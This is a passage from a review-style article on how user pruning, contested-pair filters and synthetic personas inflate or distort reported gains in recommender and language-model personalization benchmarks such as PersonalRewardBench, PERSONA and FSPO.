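However, most of the improvement in writing seems to come from information about the product or hotel, not the user. When Au and colleagues used only other people's reviews, the scores barely changed, and on hotel reviews they rose slightly. In one of their examples, a user had stayed at a hotel in downtown Seattle and titled the review "Amazing stay!" History-only retrieval produced a review of a hotel in Newark, taken from the user's earlier review. PGraphRAG retrieved other guests' reviews and described a hotel in Seattle. The Seattle review is more accurate, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything about the guest's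 preferences.

The benchmark also leaves out reviews of products or hotels that no one else reviewed, because PGraphRAG would have no other reviews to search. In the Amazon data, half of the products have just one review. People who review only such products therefore can't appear in the test, and they are the people a method that relies on other users would help least.

### Tests in recommender systems

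The same problem arises in recommender systems, which suggest products, films or places to users, and researchers there have tested it more directly. They often keep only users with at least 5, 10 or 20 recorded interactions, such as ratings, a practice they call pruning. Winter's thesis cites a review by Beel and Brunel, who found that 65% of papers testing algorithms on stored data used a dataset that was already pruned or was pruned for the study.

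Pruning can remove many users while keeping nearly all the data. In Beel and Brunel's example, a 20-rating minimum excludes up to 42% of users but keeps about 95% of interactions. The remaining users have, on average, about 14 times as many ratings as the excluded users. A researcher who checks only how much data was lost could easily miss how many users were removed.

Beel and Brunel compared six algorithms on pruned and unpruned versions of MovieLens and found better performance on the pruned one. But they had pruned both the training and test users, so the improvement could have come from learning on cleaner data or from testing on people who were easier to predict.

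Winter set out to separate these explanations. She took five datasets, kept only positive ratings where there were ratings, and reduced each dataset to three million interactions at random. She then applied minimums of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 interactions per user. The smaller minimums already removed most people from several datasets:

| Dataset | Users kept, minimum 5 | Users kept, minimum 20 | Interactions kept, minimum 20 |
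|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon CDs | 28% | 7% | 60% |
| Amazon toys | 25% | 7% | 61% |
| Gowalla (places visited) | 75% | 35% | 83% |
| MovieLens | 50% | 15% | 61% |
| Yelp | 14% | 2% | 27% |

These percentages depend on the random reduction, which shortened people's histories before Winter applied the minimum. In MovieLens, the average fell from 102 interactions per user to 11 after she removed low ratings and randomly reduced the data. That helps explain why a 20-interaction minimum kept only 15% of users in her version but 58% in Beel and Brunel's. The effect is much smaller for Gowalla, where she kept three quarters of the interactions.

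She trained eleven algorithms, including two simple baselines, on pruned data and tested them in two rounds. In the first, she also pruned the test data. In the second, she drew the test interactions from the unpruned dataset, keeping the test the same size and excluding any interactions in the training data. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when items the user chose appear nearer the top of an algorithm's list of ten.

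When the test data were pruned too, most of the traditional algorithms' scores rose at the higher minimums. With a minimum of 100, the average score was 70% higher than on the unpruned dataset for User KNN, which recommends what similar users liked, and 96% higher for Implicit MF. At minimums of 5 and 10, most traditional algorithms' scores changed little or fell slightly, so the inflation came mainly from the strictest rules. The newer algorithms were less predictable. MultiVAE, one of them, scored lower at every step.

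On unpruned test data, the traditional algorithms lost most of their advantage. User KNN averaged 0.0018 after training with a minimum of 5 and 0.0017 with a minimum of 100, while Implicit MF went from 0.0013 to 0.0014. Stricter pruning had made these algorithms look much better, but it did not improve their predictions for a broader set of users.

The algorithms' rankings also changed. With pruned test data, User KNN ranked first at every minimum on three of the five datasets. With unpruned test data, it ranked sixth or lower in 12 of 25 comparisons, and a newer algorithm called SimpleX ranked first on three datasets. A company that chose an algorithm based on the pruned test data could therefore have picked the wrong one for its users.

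Other results from the second round are harder to interpret. SimpleX's average score was more than ten times its first-round average, and DiffRec, another newer algorithm, also improved greatly at the lower minimums. Adding people with short histories should make a test harder, so something else probably changed between the rounds.

The software may be part of the explanation. Winter took her algorithms from two libraries, LensKit and RecBole. With a minimum of 5 and unpruned test data, every LensKit algorithm averaged below 0.002, while every RecBole algorithm except the random baseline averaged above 0.007. The libraries may handle users missing from the training data differently, so comparisons within one library are more reliable than the overall ranking.

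Raising the minimum in the second round also changes two things at once, because stricter pruning removes the less active users and leaves less training data. SimpleX's score fell from 0.22 with a minimum of 5 to 0.03 with a minimum of 100, but the drop could come from having fewer interactions to learn from, from missing the less active users, or from both. Training each algorithm once and then scoring it separately on active and less active users would isolate the effect of the test group.

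### What carries over to language models

Pruning users with few records has the same effect in any dataset where a few people supply most of the records. A language-model benchmark can lose a large share of its users this way and still keep nearly all its reviews or conversations. The recommender tests also show that a score can rise because the test group changed. This can happen with any method that relies on a user's past records.

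The size of the effect may not carry over from recommenders to language models. A recommender that relies only on past interactions has almost no information about a new user's preferences, while a language model can still use the request and what it learned in training. In LINEUP's news test, the shared model was right 78.3% of the time without any information about the user. A short history may therefore barely lower a language model's overall score but still eliminate the gain from personalization, or make it negative.

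Winter also measured total scores, not personalization gains. If active users are easier to predict both with and without personal data, some of the inflation cancels out when the two scores are subtracted to get the gain. The mixed results for OPPU on active and random users fit this possibility, although they could have other causes.

The language-model studies have not made the equivalent comparison. These papers tested OPPU, PER-PCS and LINEUP only on users from LaMP or LongLaMP, which excludes anyone below the minimum profile size. Profile-to-PEFT was also tested on two datasets with written descriptions of each user, but these have no behavior histories to shorten or extend. Au and colleagues tested people with very short histories, but did not test very active users on the same tasks. It is therefore unknown whether LINEUP's 2.3-point gain from one record would hold for people who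 have only one record.

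## Keeping only contested questions and responses

A pair filter keeps only certain prompts or preference pairs, usually those on which people could reasonably disagree. Personalization researchers use such filters because a pair on which everyone prefers the same response can't show whether a model has learned one person's taste. These filters also remove people from the dataset. Someone whose questions all fail the filter is dropped, and if the dataset also has a history threshold, someone who loses only some of their questions can be dropped too.

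Suppose a dataset keeps only users with at least five pairs that pass the filter, and two users start with ten pairs each. One mostly asks for stories and advice, and each of her pairs has a 70% chance of passing. The other mostly asks about software errors, and each of his pairs has a 30% chance. If pairs pass independently, she has a 95% chance of staying in the dataset and he has a 15% chance. She is about six times as likely to stay, even though her pairs are only a little over twice as likely to pass.

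### How PersonalRewardBench chose its pairs

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built PersonalRewardBench from Chatbot Arena votes and PRISM ratings. They turned each set of PRISM scores into every possible pair and dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 10%. Three filters followed:

1. Keep users with at least five preference pairs.
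2. Keep pairs that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, considers open to personal taste.
3. Drop pairs on which five LLM judges all agree.

| Filter | Chatbot Arena users left | Chatbot Arena pairs left | PRISM users left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,383 | 33,000 | 1,396 |
| At least five pairs | 1,004 | 10,092 | 1,294 |
| Open to personal taste | 353 | 3,927 | 734 |
| Judges disagree | 131 | 1,338 | 720 |

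Elsewhere, the paper gives the final PRISM count as 723, which matches the combined size of its training, validation and test groups. In the Chatbot Arena dataset, the history threshold removed 92% of users, and the two pair filters then removed 87% of those who remained. Its test set contains 89 people, about one in 150 of the original users. Most PRISM participants had enough pairs to pass the threshold, but the second filter removed 43% of them.

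The remaining Chatbot Arena users averaged about ten pairs each both before and after the pair filters. That average would probably have fallen if the filters had removed pairs but no users, so Ryan and colleagues seem to have applied the five-pair minimum again after each step.

The second filter keeps only questions whose answers reasonable people could disagree about. It removes questions with one right answer, requests for translation or reformatting, and attempts to test the model. It also removes pairs in which one response is wrong or the two barely differ. Ryan and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena's most common topics are software errors and questions about AI, so people who use the site mainly to test chatbots are especially likely to be filtered out. Some of the removed requests still involve taste. For example, one person may want a formal translation and another a casual one.

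The researchers labeled 100 Chatbot Arena examples and set aside half to test the filter. It matched their labels 83% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way because there were only 50 test examples. If a third of all pairs are truly open to personal taste, and the filter is 83% accurate both on those pairs and on the rest, 29% of the pairs it keeps would be the wrong kind. It would also discard 17% of the pairs it should keep.

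### When language models disagree

For the third filter, the five judges compared each pair in both orders, giving ten verdicts per pair. Unanimous verdicts were meant to identify pairs where the choice is obvious because one response is nonsense, and pairs where the user picked the nonsense response, by accident or on purpose.

In the second case, the filter can remove the choices of a user who sincerely prefers what all five judges reject, just as an agreement filter can. It is unclear how many such choices it removed, because the paper also calls the unanimous verdicts "100% accurate", which suggests they matched the user's choice.

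Disagreement between model judges stands in for disagreement between people, because each conversation belongs to one person and the data don't show how others would have chosen. Five models may all rate a longer answer higher even though half of users would find it tedious. They may also disagree about two responses that most people would find easy to choose between, perhaps because one model favors whichever response comes first. One question removed at this stage asked for films like the video game *Factorio*, although the answer is plainly a matter of taste.

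The filter also lowers the scores of the judges on its panel, and can lower them more than those of equally good judges outside it. Suppose a panel judge is right on 70 of 100 pairs, including 30 that the whole panel gets right. Once the filter removes those 30, the judge is right on 40 of the remaining 70, or 57%. An equally good judge from outside the panel might get only 27 of those 30 right, and would then be right on 43 of the remaining 70, or 61%.

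This matters because Ryan and colleagues also evaluate two of the panel's models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. A new prompt could change one of these models' answers enough that it behaves more like an outside judge. Its score could then rise even if the prompt contained nothing useful about the user.

### What personal data added

SynthesizeMe, the method in the same paper, builds a prompt about each user. A language model generates possible explanations for the user's earlier choices and keeps those that help predict other choices. It then writes a short description of the user, or persona, and selects some of their past choices as examples. An LLM judge receives the persona and the examples.

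Ryan and colleagues compared this with three earlier personalized reward models. GPO predicts new choices directly from examples of old ones, VPL compresses a user's choices into a short numerical code, and PAL represents each user as a mixture of a few typical tastes. They also fine-tuned an ordinary reward model that receives no information about the user. These are the percentages of test pairs predicted correctly with two sizes of Llama model, with 95% confidence intervals:

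| Method | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 53.7 ± 4.1 | 56.7 ± 4.1 | 52.8 ± 1.2 | 54.4 ± 1.2 |
| LLM judge + SynthesizeMe | 61.6 ± 4.0 | 62.0 ± 4.0 | 55.2 ± 1.3 | 57.0 ± 1.3 |
| GPO | 56.7 ± 4.1 | 58.1 ± 4.1 | 56.5 ± 1.2 | 55.7 ± 1.2 |
| VPL | 54.9 ± 5.7 | not tested | 58.2 ± 1.8 | not tested |
| PAL | 56.7 ± 5.8 | not tested | 54.2 ± 1.7 | not tested |
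| Ordinary reward model | 68.3 ± 5.5 | 71.5 ± 5.1 | 64.3 ± 1.7 | 63.5 ± 1.7 |
| Ordinary reward model + personas | 67.3 ± 5.5 | 72.2 ± 5.3 | 63.1 ± 1.7 | 64.0 ± 1.7 |

SynthesizeMe improved the judges in all four columns, by 2 to 8 points. With a smaller 3B model, it added only about half a point on either dataset. The paper's headline gain of 4.4 points on Chatbot Arena is measured against a stronger baseline, a judge that had a running list of facts about the user.

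The past choices seem to matter more than the persona. With the 70B model on Chatbot Arena, examples of those choices scored 62.0% with or without a persona. A persona alone scored 53.7%, below the judge with no personal data.

The panel's effect on its own members can't explain all of these gains, because the 8B model wasn't on the panel and improved the most. SynthesizeMe also helped three newer Qwen models on both datasets, though only three of those six improvements were statistically significant. Two Gemini 2.5 models got slightly worse on Chatbot Arena and slightly better on PRISM.

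The Chatbot Arena results are imprecise because the test has only 284 pairs. That count comes from *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from Community Alignment's. The judges' exact scores are consistent with 568 verdicts, so each pair was probably judged twice, once in each order. Treating the two verdicts on a pair as independent would make the judges' intervals too narrow.

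### The reward model that ignores the user

The ordinary reward model beat every LLM judge and every earlier personalized reward model in the table. Adding personas changed little. With the 70B model on Chatbot Arena, they raised the number of correct predictions from 203 to 205 out of 284, and with the 8B model they lowered it from 194 to 191.

This comparison isn't a fair test of whether personal data helps, because the ordinary model had far more training data. Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered datasets, leaving out only the pairs used to score the test users. It had about 23,000 training pairs from Chatbot Arena, while the filtered benchmark has only 305, from 23 training users. The filter was meant to make the test more personal, but it also removed almost all the data from which personalized models could learn what people have in common.

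The unfiltered PRISM data may also have given the ordinary model an unfair advantage. PRISM yields several pairs per message, so a pair that the filters removed could come from the same message as a test pair. If such pairs stayed in the training data, the model could have learned something about the test answers from them. This can't explain the larger lead on Chatbot Arena, where each conversation yields only one pair.

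The ordinary model's score of 71.5% also suggests that people would agree on many of the pairs that divided the LLM judges, because disagreement between people limits the accuracy of a model that doesn't know who is choosing.

### Accuracy and the length of a user's history

Ryan and colleagues also report that SynthesizeMe's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rises by about 0.8 points for each additional past choice, from 2 to 15. For each number, they kept only users with at least that many past choices and randomly sampled that many of each user's choices. The group of users therefore changes as the number increases, so someone with three past choices is included at 2 but not at 15.

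Part of the rise could occur because active users are easier to predict, even without more data. The test users have fewer than six earlier pairs each on average, so the far end of the curve is also based on few people. LINEUP's shortened-history test kept the mix of users the same.

PRISM showed no similar rise. Ryan and colleagues suggest that additional pairs in PRISM mostly come from longer conversations on the same topics, so they add less information about the person.

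### From contested pairs to all pairs

A gain on contested pairs overstates the gain on all pairs if personalization helps less on the rest. Suppose 40% of pairs are uncontested and personalization adds nothing there, but adds 5 points on the other 60%. A benchmark that keeps only contested pairs reports a gain of 5. On the full data the gain is

$$0.6\times 5+0.4\times 0=3\text{ points}.$$

The gap can be much wider. PersonalRewardBench kept 13% of the pairs from Chatbot Arena users who met the history threshold. If SynthesizeMe's 4.4-point gain applied to the kept pairs and the gain on the discarded pairs were zero, the overall gain for these users would be about 0.6 points. The true figure could be higher, because the filters also removed some pairs that involve taste.

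The full gain could also be lower, because personal data may do harm where people agree. If personalization lowers the score by 2 points on the uncontested pairs in the invented example, the full gain falls to 2.2, while the benchmark still shows 5. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found such harm when they fine-tuned a reward model on individual users' choices and tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark. For two datasets with strongly conflicting preferences, its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%. A benchmark without uncontested pairs would miss much of this damage.

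### Simulated users built to disagree

Simulated users make the effect easier to measure, since researchers know exactly where the users disagree. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested VPL on a small dataset of sentences about pets. Both simulated groups like birds most and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs, so they disagree on only one of the six possible comparisons between animals.

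On that comparison alone, VPL was right 100% of the time and an ordinary reward model 63%, a gain of 37 points. When the researchers removed the filter and included all six comparisons, VPL still scored 100% but the ordinary model rose to 95%, so the gain shrank to 5 points.

Poddar and colleagues' larger dataset comes only in a filtered version. They built it from UltraFeedback, which contains 64,000 pairs of responses with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They simulated one user who always chooses the more helpful response and another who always chooses the more honest one. They then removed every pair on which the two agreed or had no preference, leaving about 4,000.

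In this design, the two users give opposite answers to every pair, so an ordinary reward model, which has no information about which one is choosing, must be wrong half the time. The ordinary model scored 49.8% and VPL scored 74.8%. If VPL gained nothing on the other 60,000 pairs, its gain across the whole dataset would be about 1.6 points instead of 25, although some of those pairs are ties with no right answer to predict.

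A version with four simulated users kept about 7,500 pairs per user, including some on which several users agree. VPL's gain on this version was 8 points. In a separate test where all the choices came from one simulated user, VPL scored 77.2% and the ordinary model 77.0%, so VPL didn't lose accuracy when there was nothing to personalize.

The filter can also make a user's history unusually informative. In the pets experiment, the one to four past choices that VPL received were all between cats and dogs, so each revealed the user's group. If four past choices were drawn at random from the six kinds of comparison, there would be a 48% chance that none was between cats and dogs, and VPL would have no way to tell the groups apart. Even the 5-point gain on the full pets dataset is therefore probably larger than it would be with ordinary histories.

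### Why researchers want contested pairs

Uncontested pairs can't show that personalization works, because an ordinary reward model can learn a preference everyone shares without knowing who the user is. Including these pairs also makes a test less efficient. If 40% of pairs are uncontested, researchers need 1,667 pairs to get 1,000 that can reveal a difference between methods, and they may have to pay for model calls on all of them.

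Dong and colleagues give this argument a measurable form. They estimate the "room for personalization", which is the gap between how well a shared preference predicts each person's choices and how consistently people make those choices. They compared three datasets:

| Dataset | Whose choices | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs with at least 30% dissent | Match between each user and the majority |
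|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Six simulated users | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | Five human annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

The first measure of disagreement depends partly on the number of users. If each user has a 90% chance of choosing response A, five users will disagree on 41% of pairs and eight users on 57%. The 30% rule is less sensitive to a single dissenter, which is why Personal-LLM looks much less contested by that measure.

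Dong and colleagues think people are unlikely to be more than 90% consistent. On TL;DR, that limits the possible gain to about 3 to 9 points, though the true limit may be somewhat higher because each person's own vote helps decide the majority. The simulated users in P-SOUPS are perfectly consistent, so the possible gain there is 41 to 49 points.

The results followed this pattern, with personalization helping most on P-SOUPS. On TL;DR, every method performed about equally well except retrieval, which did worse. A benchmark like TL;DR would therefore be poor for choosing between personalization methods. But it was the only one of the three with human choices, and those came from the five annotators who had labeled the most. A small gain may be the correct result for tasks where people mostly agree.

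Contested pairs are useful for finding out which method best handles differences in taste. To estimate how much users will benefit, researchers also need to know how often such differences arise and how the method performs on the remaining pairs.

### Papers that reuse the benchmark

Public datasets with repeated choices from the same people are rare, so later researchers often use PersonalRewardBench unchanged. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses both its Chatbot Arena and PRISM parts. Zhang and colleagues use the same split between training and test users for EpiPersona, which tries to separate a user's lasting traits from the needs of one conversation. Reusing the benchmark makes scores easier to compare, but it also means that each new result depends on the original filters.

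It can carry over the small training set as well. Zhang and colleagues included an ordinary reward model as a baseline, and it scored far lower than the one Ryan and colleagues had trained on unfiltered data with the same base models:

| Reward model | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from Zhang and colleagues | 51.9% | 54.1% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
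| EpiPersona | 59.6% | 57.5% | 60.2% | 58.5% |
| Ordinary, unfiltered training data, from Ryan and colleagues | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |

EpiPersona beats the first baseline and loses to the second in every column. Differences in training data probably explain most of the gap between the two baselines, though the teams may also have used different settings. The EpiPersona paper reports the same GPO and VPL scores as Ryan and colleagues but leaves out their stronger ordinary model. Its readers can see that EpiPersona makes good use of a small filtered dataset, but not that an ordinary model trained on more data does better.

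Without personal data, Llama-3.3-70B judged 64.2% of the Chatbot Arena pairs correctly in Zhang and colleagues' test, compared with 56.7% in the original test, a difference larger than SynthesizeMe's headline gain. When Zhang and colleagues ran SynthesizeMe with this judge, its best score was 64.4%, a gain of only 0.2 points, though it still added up to 1.8 points on PRISM. Some of the original gain on Chatbot Arena may therefore have come from the weak starting prompt, or from the panel filter's removal of pairs that this judge got right.

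Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) object in *Personalized RewardBench* that PersonalRewardBench selects suitable questions without checking that the responses match a particular user's needs. Their own benchmark has 2,830 users with one question each. For every question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to meet criteria drawn from the user's account of what they wanted, and another to avoid them. Every pair is therefore designed to be personal, but no user chose between the responses. Human raters gave the responses that avoided the criteria somewhat lower marks for general quality, which may help explain why models with no information about the user still picked the right response up to 76% of the time.

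Ma and colleagues then tested whether accuracy on each benchmark predicted which reward models would be most useful in practice. They ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by how well each guided a small language model, either by picking the best of 16 responses or through reinforcement learning. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14 for the two parts of PersonalRewardBench, and 0.26 and 0.37 for the new benchmark.

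These results are weak evidence for either benchmark. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The new benchmark also had an advantage because the LLM judge scored the language model's answers using the same personal criteria that had shaped the benchmark's pairs.

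## Replacing real users with selected or synthetic profiles

Some personalization datasets contain no real users. Researchers write or generate profiles of imaginary people, often called personas, and have a language model choose between responses as each person would. This avoids the problems of recruiting people, but researchers' choices about which profiles to create and discard can also bias results.

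### Why researchers use synthetic profiles

When studies replace real users, the reasons are usually cost and privacy. *COPE* (2026) describes a method that updates its model of each user over 51 interactions. Recruiting many people for the whole process would be expensive and require careful privacy protection, so the experiments use simulated users and leave tests on real ones to later studies.

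Simulated users are also always available. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile et al., 2024) points out that they can rate each new model's answers, while PRISM's participants can't. Researchers also know exactly what a simulated user is supposed to like. When *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu et al., 2025) gave a model the full profiles of its simulated users, the model's answers beat a generic model's 90.9% of the time. That win rate served as a target for methods that had to infer users' tastes from a few past choices. Researchers can't set such a target for real people, because they don't have complete descriptions of them.

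Many studies are vague about whom their profiles represent. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of 63 studies, found that 43% aimed at an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35% explicitly discussed representativeness.

### How PERSONA built its users

PERSONA contains 1,586 synthetic Americans. Castricato and colleagues created them in four steps:

1. They drew traits such as age and income from the American Community Survey, whose records describe real people.
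2. GPT-4 checked whether the traits fit together, which removed about 8.5% of the combinations.
3. They added personality scores based on published statistics, and quirks from a hand-picked list.
4. GPT-4 wrote the open-ended details, such as the person's lifestyle.

The check in the second step is meant to catch errors, such as a child with a huge salary. But it relies on GPT-4's plausibility ratings, so it can also reject unusual combinations of traits that real people have. Suppose 10% of profiles have such combinations, and the check rejects 40% of those and 5% of the rest. It removes only 8.5% of profiles overall, but the unusual group's share falls from 10% to 6.6%.

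PERSONA mainly checked demographic facts. The same kind of check on a finished profile could remove people with mixed views, such as a gun owner who wants stricter gun laws. Even without a check, such people can be missing if the model that writes the profiles gives each person the opinions it predicts are typical.

Castricato and colleagues also filtered the prompts, which came from PRISM. They dropped those without a question mark or with fewer than five words, and then those that GPT-4 predicted wouldn't divide opinion. This left 3,868 of 8,011 prompts, so PERSONA has a pair filter as well.

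To create a preference pair, GPT-4 answered a question without seeing the profile, then rewrote its answer to suit the person. The dataset is built on the assumption that the person always prefers the rewritten answer. GPT-4 chose that answer 96% of the time when it played the person, but this is weak support for the assumption because the same model had written both answers.

The rewriting instructions also described each of the 1,586 people as someone who "prefers short answers" and required the new version to be shorter than the original. If GPT-4 followed these instructions, a reward model could get every pair right by picking the shorter answer, without learning anything about the user. PRISM's real participants, however, slightly favored longer answers.

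Castricato and colleagues compared the simulated choices with human ones. They recruited 80 people on Prolific and assigned each of them one of 20 profiles. GPT-4's choices mostly agreed well with theirs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.6 to 0.8. However, the researchers had told participants to answer as the person in the profile, not according to their own preferences. The result therefore shows that people and GPT-4 imagine a described person in similar ways, but real people who fit the description might choose differently.

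### When a model invents the details

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured what happens as a model writes more of each profile. (They are a different team from the one behind PluriHarms.) They generated about a million profiles with six open models, using four levels of detail:

| Type of profile | Where the details come from |
|---|---|
| Census only | Census data on age, sex, race and state |
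| Objective | A model adds facts such as income and occupation, chosen from fixed lists |
| Subjective | A model also adds traits such as political affiliation and leisure interests |
| Descriptive | A model writes a free-form description based on the census data |

Language models then simulated how these people would vote in US presidential elections, using 1,000 profiles per state for each type. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the profiles and simulated the votes for 2024, the census-only profiles came closest to the real result. As the model added more detail to the profiles, the simulated vote shifted left until every state went Democratic, although Donald Trump won the real election. The 2016 and 2020 simulations also shifted left, even though the models' training data probably included those results.

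The invented details must have caused this drift, because the voting model stayed the same and only the profiles changed. Political affiliation is likely one of those details. If a model makes too many people Democrats when it writes their profiles, that largely determines the election result.

The profiles also became more cheerful, and the descriptive ones often used words like "love," "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. Simulated people with these profiles were more likely to choose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no real answers to compare these choices with, so the results show a drift but not the size of the error. The team also simulated answers to 500 questions from real opinion surveys, and the type of profile affected how closely those answers matched the public's. Prompts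 that asked for neutrality made no substantial difference. One model, Yi-34B, leaned right instead of left, so the direction of the drift can depend on the model.

More detailed profiles can make simulated opinions more realistic. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), 68% of people in a Korean survey chose the first option on a question about environmental priorities. The simulated figure was 90% with full profiles, 95% with only demographic traits, and 100% with only Korean nationality. Even full profiles produced far more agreement than the real survey found.

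Simulated people also vary too little within groups. On another question in that study, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people matched in the same way. A set of profiles can therefore match the census and still leave out most of the disagreement that personalization is meant to handle. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) makes the general point that correct demographics don't prevent bias if the simulated answers within each group are wrong.

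This matters for collections such as NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas. Its demographic traits follow official statistics, but a language model writes each persona's background, hobbies and outlook (*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, 2026).

### Making vague people decisive

A short profile often doesn't determine which response the person would prefer. For example, it may not mention food, so a model playing the person might prefer vegan recipes in one pair of responses and a steakhouse in the next. To fix this, Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o go through the pairs one at a time. When a profile didn't determine the choice, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a sentence to the profile to justify it. They argue that these random choices make the profiles less stereotyped, but the choices may also produce combinations of tastes that are rare in real people.

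The rewriting made simulated users much more decisive. The average entropy of their choices, a measure of unpredictability, fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. If every pair were equally hard to predict, a user shown the same pair repeatedly would pick their preferred option 97% of the time instead of 66%. Those percentages would also be the highest accuracy any method could reach in predicting the user's choices. Dong and colleagues put that ceiling at roughly 90% for real people.

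Singh and colleagues also discarded pairs when the judge changed its choice after the order of the responses was reversed. They filtered both the training and test data this way, so the test left out many of the close choices that real users face. They also limited disagreement between users and regenerated data when users differed too much, unlike datasets whose simulated users are designed to disagree.

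### How BenchPreS removed unclear cases

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model ignores a stored preference when it doesn't suit the situation. For example, a user may enjoy jokes and emojis in everyday chat, but they don't belong in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. The benchmark combines ten synthetic profiles with 39 situations, such as writing to a tax agent or a bank. Each profile has about 152 details, including five preferences.

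Yoon and colleagues had three coauthors independently decide which preferences suited which situations. They kept only the cases on which all three agreed, which removed 5.7% of the candidate preferences. In one type of borderline case, some annotators thought unusual formatting made a formal message easier to read, while others found it inappropriate.

The 5.7% figure understates how selective the benchmark is. Yoon and colleagues also dropped ten of the original 49 situations, including negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner, because the right answer could depend on culture or personal relationships. Annotators chose preferences that clearly did or didn't fit, so high agreement is unsurprising.

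Unanimity among three people doesn't prove that nearly everyone would agree. If 80% of people consider a preference inappropriate and 20% consider it fine, three randomly chosen people will all agree 52% of the time. The three authors came from different age groups and cultural backgrounds, which helps, but they had worked on the same project.

Yoon and colleagues acknowledge these limits, calling BenchPreS "a controlled diagnostic benchmark rather than a real-user preference study." Synthetic profiles let them keep a model's stored information fixed, change the situation and assign a definite right answer. The profiles also avoid problems with privacy, consent and reproducibility.

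The filters suit that purpose. GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences it should have ignored, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%. The cases are clear, so disagreement about manners can't easily explain these error rates. But the figures don't estimate how often users run into the problem, because about two thirds of the preferences in each situation are ones the model should ignore, and many are extreme, such as writing as a comedian or using the format of a school newsletter.

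### How much of the gain survives with real people

FSPO (few-shot preference optimization) trains a model on many simulated users so that it can adapt to a new user from a few past choices. Its largest test, on general questions, used 1,500 simulated users, although one passage in the paper calls them "real users." With these users, FSPO's answers beat those of the same model without personalization 82.6% of the time.

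Singh and colleagues then tested the model on 50 people from Prolific, evenly split by gender and continent. Each person chose between two responses to nine questions, and the model used those choices to personalize its answers to 11 more. The personalized answers beat the generic model's answers 68.2% of the time. Since 50% would mean no improvement, the gain fell from 32.6 points to 18.2, a little over half its earlier size.

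Part of that drop may come from differences between the tests. For the human study, Singh and colleagues matched the two models' answers on length, formatting and number of viewpoints, so FSPO could not win on those features. They also chose the questions themselves and avoided any about values, so the result mainly applies to recommendations, such as what to do at the weekend.

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, ran a larger human test of USERALIGN, a method that generates a pool of possible answers to a question and asks the user to compare a few pairs. USERALIGN narrows the pool quickly by treating each choice as perfectly reliable, then picks the answer the user seems likely to prefer.

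The researchers recruited 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, and paid them $1.80 for a session of about seven and a half minutes. Half acted out a short profile, such as a 36-year-old who loves classic adventure games, and the other half followed their own tastes. The two tasks were choosing food suggestions and choosing images of video game heroes.

This table shows how often the selected answer beat a standard answer from the same model. "Random pairs" is a simpler method that asks users to compare randomly chosen pairs. The human results come after 10 comparisons for food and 20 for images:

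| Task and method | Simulated users | People acting out a profile | People using their own tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food: random answer | 54.0% | 44.2% | 43.8% |
| Food: random pairs | 88.7% | 78.3% | 76.7% |
| Food: USERALIGN | 100% (about 11 comparisons) | 89.2% | 85.8% |
| Images: random answer | 40.7% | 46.9% | 42.3% |
| Images: random pairs | 77.3% | 81.5% | 79.2% |
| Images: USERALIGN | 86.0% (about 34 comparisons) | 90.0% | 82.4% |

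The fairest measure of the personalization gain is the improvement over a random answer from the same pool. On the food task, USERALIGN gained 46 points with simulated users and 42 with people using their own tastes, about nine tenths as much. For random pairs, the gain was almost the same with simulated users and real people on both tasks.

USERALIGN may have held up better than FSPO because it learns from the current user's choices about the question it is answering. FSPO had to apply what it learned from simulated users to real people and then to new questions.

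USERALIGN did somewhat better with people acting out a profile than with people using their own tastes. On images, it beat random pairs by 8.5 points with profiles and 3.2 points without them, and 3.2 points is too small to distinguish from zero with 120 sessions per group. The better results with profiles would fit with a short profile making choices clearer, but the differences are small enough to be chance.

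Simulated users can also make a system look better by being easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers of the same automated service agent. The simulated customers were too cooperative and gave complete information too early, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating customers.

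Predicting one person's reaction seems especially hard. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four LLM judges predicted which parts of personalized research reports real users had liked. They did no better than always answering "liked", which would be right two thirds of the time because the test included two liked items for every disliked one.

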